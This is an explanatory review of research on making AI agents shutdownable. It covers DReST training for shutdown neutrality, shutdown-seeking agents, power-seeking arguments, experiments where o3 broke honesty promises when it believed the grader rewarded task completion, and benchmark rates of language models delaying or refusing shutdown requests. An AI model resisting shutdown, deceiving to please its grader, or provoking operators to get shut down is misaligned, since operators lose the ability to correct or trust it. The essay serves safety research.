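Standard training gives an agent no reason to choose at random, because an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, create a reason with a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of short runs in the same gridworld, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the run. For a coin of value $c$ in run $i$ of the series, it receives

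$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current run's length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent chooses the same length again.

Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coins for the length it chose, so that $c/m$ is 1. After ten long runs in a row, another long run earns $0.9^{10-5}$, or 0.59, and a short one earns $0.9^{-5}$, or 1.69. Over a series of 64 runs, always choosing the same length earns about 19, while choosing between them with equal probability each time earns about 67 on average. The agent can't follow a schedule of alternating lengths because it can't tell from its observations which run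 of the series it is in.

Thornley and colleagues state as a theorem that the best policy always chooses each length equally often. This is true for short series of runs but not for the series of 64 they used. The reward for a neglected length grows exponentially, so a policy that picks one length 30 percent of the time earns 67.6 on average, compared with 66.9 for an even split. The gain is only 1 percent and the better policy still chooses randomly, so the error matters more for the theorem than for the method.

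In the main gridworld, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ordinary agents, trained only on the value of the coins, pressed the button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and then collected the best coin for the length they had chosen. Neutrality, measured as the entropy of the choice of length, is 0 for an agent that always picks the same length and 1 for an even split. It averaged 0.20 for the ordinary agents and 0.99 for the DReST agents. The ordinary agents collected 94 percent of the coins available for their chosen lengths, and the DReST agents collected 90 percent.

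The formula needs $m$, which designers won't know for most real tasks. In another test without it, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other. At that level, the agent still picks its less common length at least 11 percent of the time.

### Larger agents and language models

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and to gridworlds unseen in training. DReST agents trained with PPO or A2C scored about 0.75 for neutrality. They also collected more of the available coins than ordinary agents did, by 11 percent with PPO and 18 percent with A2C. The ordinary agents had done better on the training gridworlds, so random choice may have kept the DReST agents from overfitting. However, the coin score doesn't penalize an agent for choosing a short run with few coins, so it is a poor measure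 of how much work people would get from such an agent.

The same project trained two small language models on questions with four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen3-8B assigned the long runs a probability of 99.5 percent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned them 79 percent. After training, both models assigned the long runs close to 50 percent and almost never chose a bad run.

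*Towards shutdownable agents* reports a harder test with the same structure as the parcel example. In 500 new questions, the model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every possible length. The table shows the average probability the model gave to this choice and the share of questions on which it was the most likely answer.

| Model | Probability before | After | Most likely answer before | After |
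|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

Both models moved past or away from 50 percent, whereas answering more randomly would have moved them towards it. On control questions, the trained Qwen model still favoured delaying shutdown when this raised its score at every length, as a neutral agent should. The trained Llama model became reluctant to delay shutdown even then, so it seems to have learned something broader, closer to not interfering with shutdown.

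This is good evidence that training on choices between fixed runs carries over to choices under uncertainty, but weaker evidence about agents that could resist shutdown while working. The models answered multiple-choice questions that stated the probabilities, and they still gave the option that required a sacrifice a probability of 23 to 30 percent, where full neutrality would require zero.

### Agents that aim to be shut down

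Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose the opposite of indifference, an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People block the agent from reaching this goal until it has done enough useful work. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the agent learns to break codes, it will open the safe and shut itself down before it uses the skill on anything else, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Martin and colleagues had tentatively suggested something similar, an agent with negative rewards that would destroy itself once it was capable enough, but they warned that such an agent would itself be a risk.

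Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages in making shutdown an agent's goal. Shutdown is easier to define than human welfare, for example as computer use falling below a threshold, and a designer can reward it directly by putting a shutdown button in the training environment. It is also a goal that an agent can finish. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep recounting them or making more, whereas an agent that has shut down can't take any further precautions.

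The obvious objection is that the agent may misbehave to get itself shut down. If its assigned work takes ten hours and alarming its operators takes a minute, alarming them is the quicker way to be shut down, much as knocking over the bin was the quicker way for a parcel robot with negative rewards to end its episode. Operators could refuse to shut down a misbehaving agent, but then they couldn't use the off switch when they most need it. Thornley and colleagues add that the agent might do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on.

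Goldstein and Robinson argue that manipulation of this kind is not such a serious problem, because people could let an agent shut down as soon as it began trying to overpower them. That would end the immediate danger, but it would also give the agent the shutdown it sought, and an agent that was still learning would have more reason to try again.

They also acknowledge that training might instil a slightly different goal, such as pressing the button instead of shutting down. An agent with that goal would have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. So far the case for shutdown-seeking agents rests on argument, and *Towards shutdownable agents* does not include them in its short list of proposals with experimental support.

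### From endings in training to shutdown in use

Suppose an engineer has trained a walking robot with positive rewards and recorded every fall as a termination. To conclude that the robot will resist its off switch, the engineer has to assume all of the following:

1. Endings cost the agent reward during training.
2. The agent could affect when episodes ended, and training found the actions that did so.
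3. Training produced a general tendency to keep going, beyond responses to particular dangers.
4. The agent responds to a shutdown in use as it did to endings in training.
5. This tendency outweighs everything else the agent has learned, such as following instructions.

If endings saved the agent from penalties, the same chain leads to an agent that seeks shutdown.

The engineer can check the claims about rewards and actions against the training program and its records. They are probably true for this robot, but more doubtful for a language model trained with GRPO. Such a model usually receives one score for a finished answer, so stopping early doesn't cut off a stream of rewards. Continuing helps only if it improves the answer. Training therefore pushes the model to finish the task, and once it has finished, it gains nothing by running longer.

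The assumption of a general tendency is much harder to support. A robot that has learned to keep its balance may have learned nothing about endings in general, just as the robot that followed the detour had no entry for stairs in its table. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner (2022) for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward. It also mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right. On this view, reward determines which behaviour survives training, but the agent need not pursue reward. The size of the continuation value therefore can't show what the agent will do when its learned habits and the reward function favour different actions.

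This view weakens the inference but doesn't refute it. If training included falls, collisions, timeouts and human stops, and the same few actions prevented all of them, a general tendency to prolong episodes might be the simplest thing for a network to learn. A network trained on a robot whose only failures were falls has much less to generalise from, and the robot's off switch may not appear in its observations.

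An agent might also avoid shutdown for reasons unrelated to how its training episodes ended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an argument from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Shutting down rules out every other state. If the agent could settle in any of six other states and each state's reward were drawn at random, shutdown would be the best choice in one in seven cases.

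Training narrows down an agent's possible goals, but most of those left may still favor avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers situations from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards for the new states could then take many values without affecting how well the agent did in training. Suppose shutdown gives its reward once, while the agent can revisit another state every second step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, those visits are worth 5.3 times that state's reward in total. If shutdown's reward is 10 and the other state's is 1, shutting down is best, but swapping the rewards makes continuing best. If the rewards are 3 and 2, continuing is best either way round. The argument requires positive rewards, since with −3 and −2 shutting down is best either way round. Like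 the sum over possible goals, it also assumes that the agent optimally pursues some reward function, which the view of reward as a shaping force calls into question.

### Models that track the grader

Some language models seem to take account of what their training rewards. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

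The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Because the experiment compared copies of the same model with opposite beliefs, the results are strong evidence that the beliefs affected the behaviour. They also suggest that reinforcement learning increased the effect, although the trend varied between tasks.

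These results weaken the claim that reward only shapes habits. They don't imply that a reward-seeking model will resist shutdown, because its response would depend on what it expected the grader to reward. It would stop when asked if it expected a reward for obedience, but might carry on if it expected credit only for finished work. The experiments didn't vary how episodes ended or ask the models to shut down.

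A tendency can also spread in training without being rewarded or represented as a goal. In a small simulation with GRPO, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave each possible action a quality that determined its reward and a separate trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common if it tended to occur in high-quality actions and less common if it tended to occur in poor ones. If no action showed the trait, it couldn't spread. Similarly, if attempts that ignore distracting messages succeed more often than those that don't, training would favour ignoring messages. The agent might then ignore a request to shut down, even if termination had never carried a penalty.

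### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that some leading language models resisted being shut down. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) says that later work by the same team found that some models did so to complete an unfinished task. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) cites work from July 2025 in which Rajamanoharan and Nanda explored a rival explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. A model that has orders to finish its work and also learns that a shutdown is coming has to guess which matters more to the person in charge. It could then carry on because it misread the instructions, without any tendency towards self-preservation.

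Biyani and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by telling models directly to stop. They inserted one of six shutdown requests into records of half-finished work and recorded what the model did next. The records came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a command line), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations with developers. The model could first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. On the two sets of test problems, the researchers also ran a version without this check. The table gives the percentage of responses that put off the shutdown, refused it or simply continued the task.

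| Model | SWE-bench: check | No check | Terminal-Bench: check | No check | SWE-chat: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

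Much of the apparent resistance disappeared when models could check who was asking them to stop. Ignoring an unverified request can be good security, since an attacker might have planted it. When the experimenters hid fake requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one, and Qwen for none. In the version with the check, the experimenters also told models about the trusted operator and listed stopping as an available action, so verification may not explain the whole improvement.

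Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine in 61 percent of the responses that failed to comply, or about 0.9 percent of all responses. Kimi verified one request but put off stopping because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix.

The reasons models gave for not complying suggest that they were trying to finish the task. On SWE-chat, about a quarter of non-compliant responses put the task first, and in others the model argued that it was nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, however, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious. On SWE-bench, half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. Differences in compliance between requests are more informative. Models complied most often when the message said that the task was cancelled and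 that nobody would use their changes. This fits a tendency to finish the work better than a tendency to keep running for its own sake, which should not depend on whether the work still matters.

The timing of non-compliance gives less clear support. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the record to 1.2 percent near the end, as one would expect if models were reluctant to abandon nearly finished work. On Terminal-Bench it peaked in the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

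Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the models' instructions, so the rates may not apply to a model that acquired a harmful goal in training. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request would also have scored as fully compliant.

None of these tests shows whether episode termination in training caused the models' behavior, because they compare finished models whose training differed in data, rewards, safety measures and much else. To isolate its effect, an experimenter would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, change only how the learner treats endings or the sign of the rewards that follow, and then ask each copy to shut down in a setting it had never seen. The DReST experiments come closest, since they test the same language models before and after training that changes how run length affects reward. But the training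 questions were about runs of different lengths, and the experiments compared the trained models with the originals, not with copies trained on the same questions with an ordinary reward.
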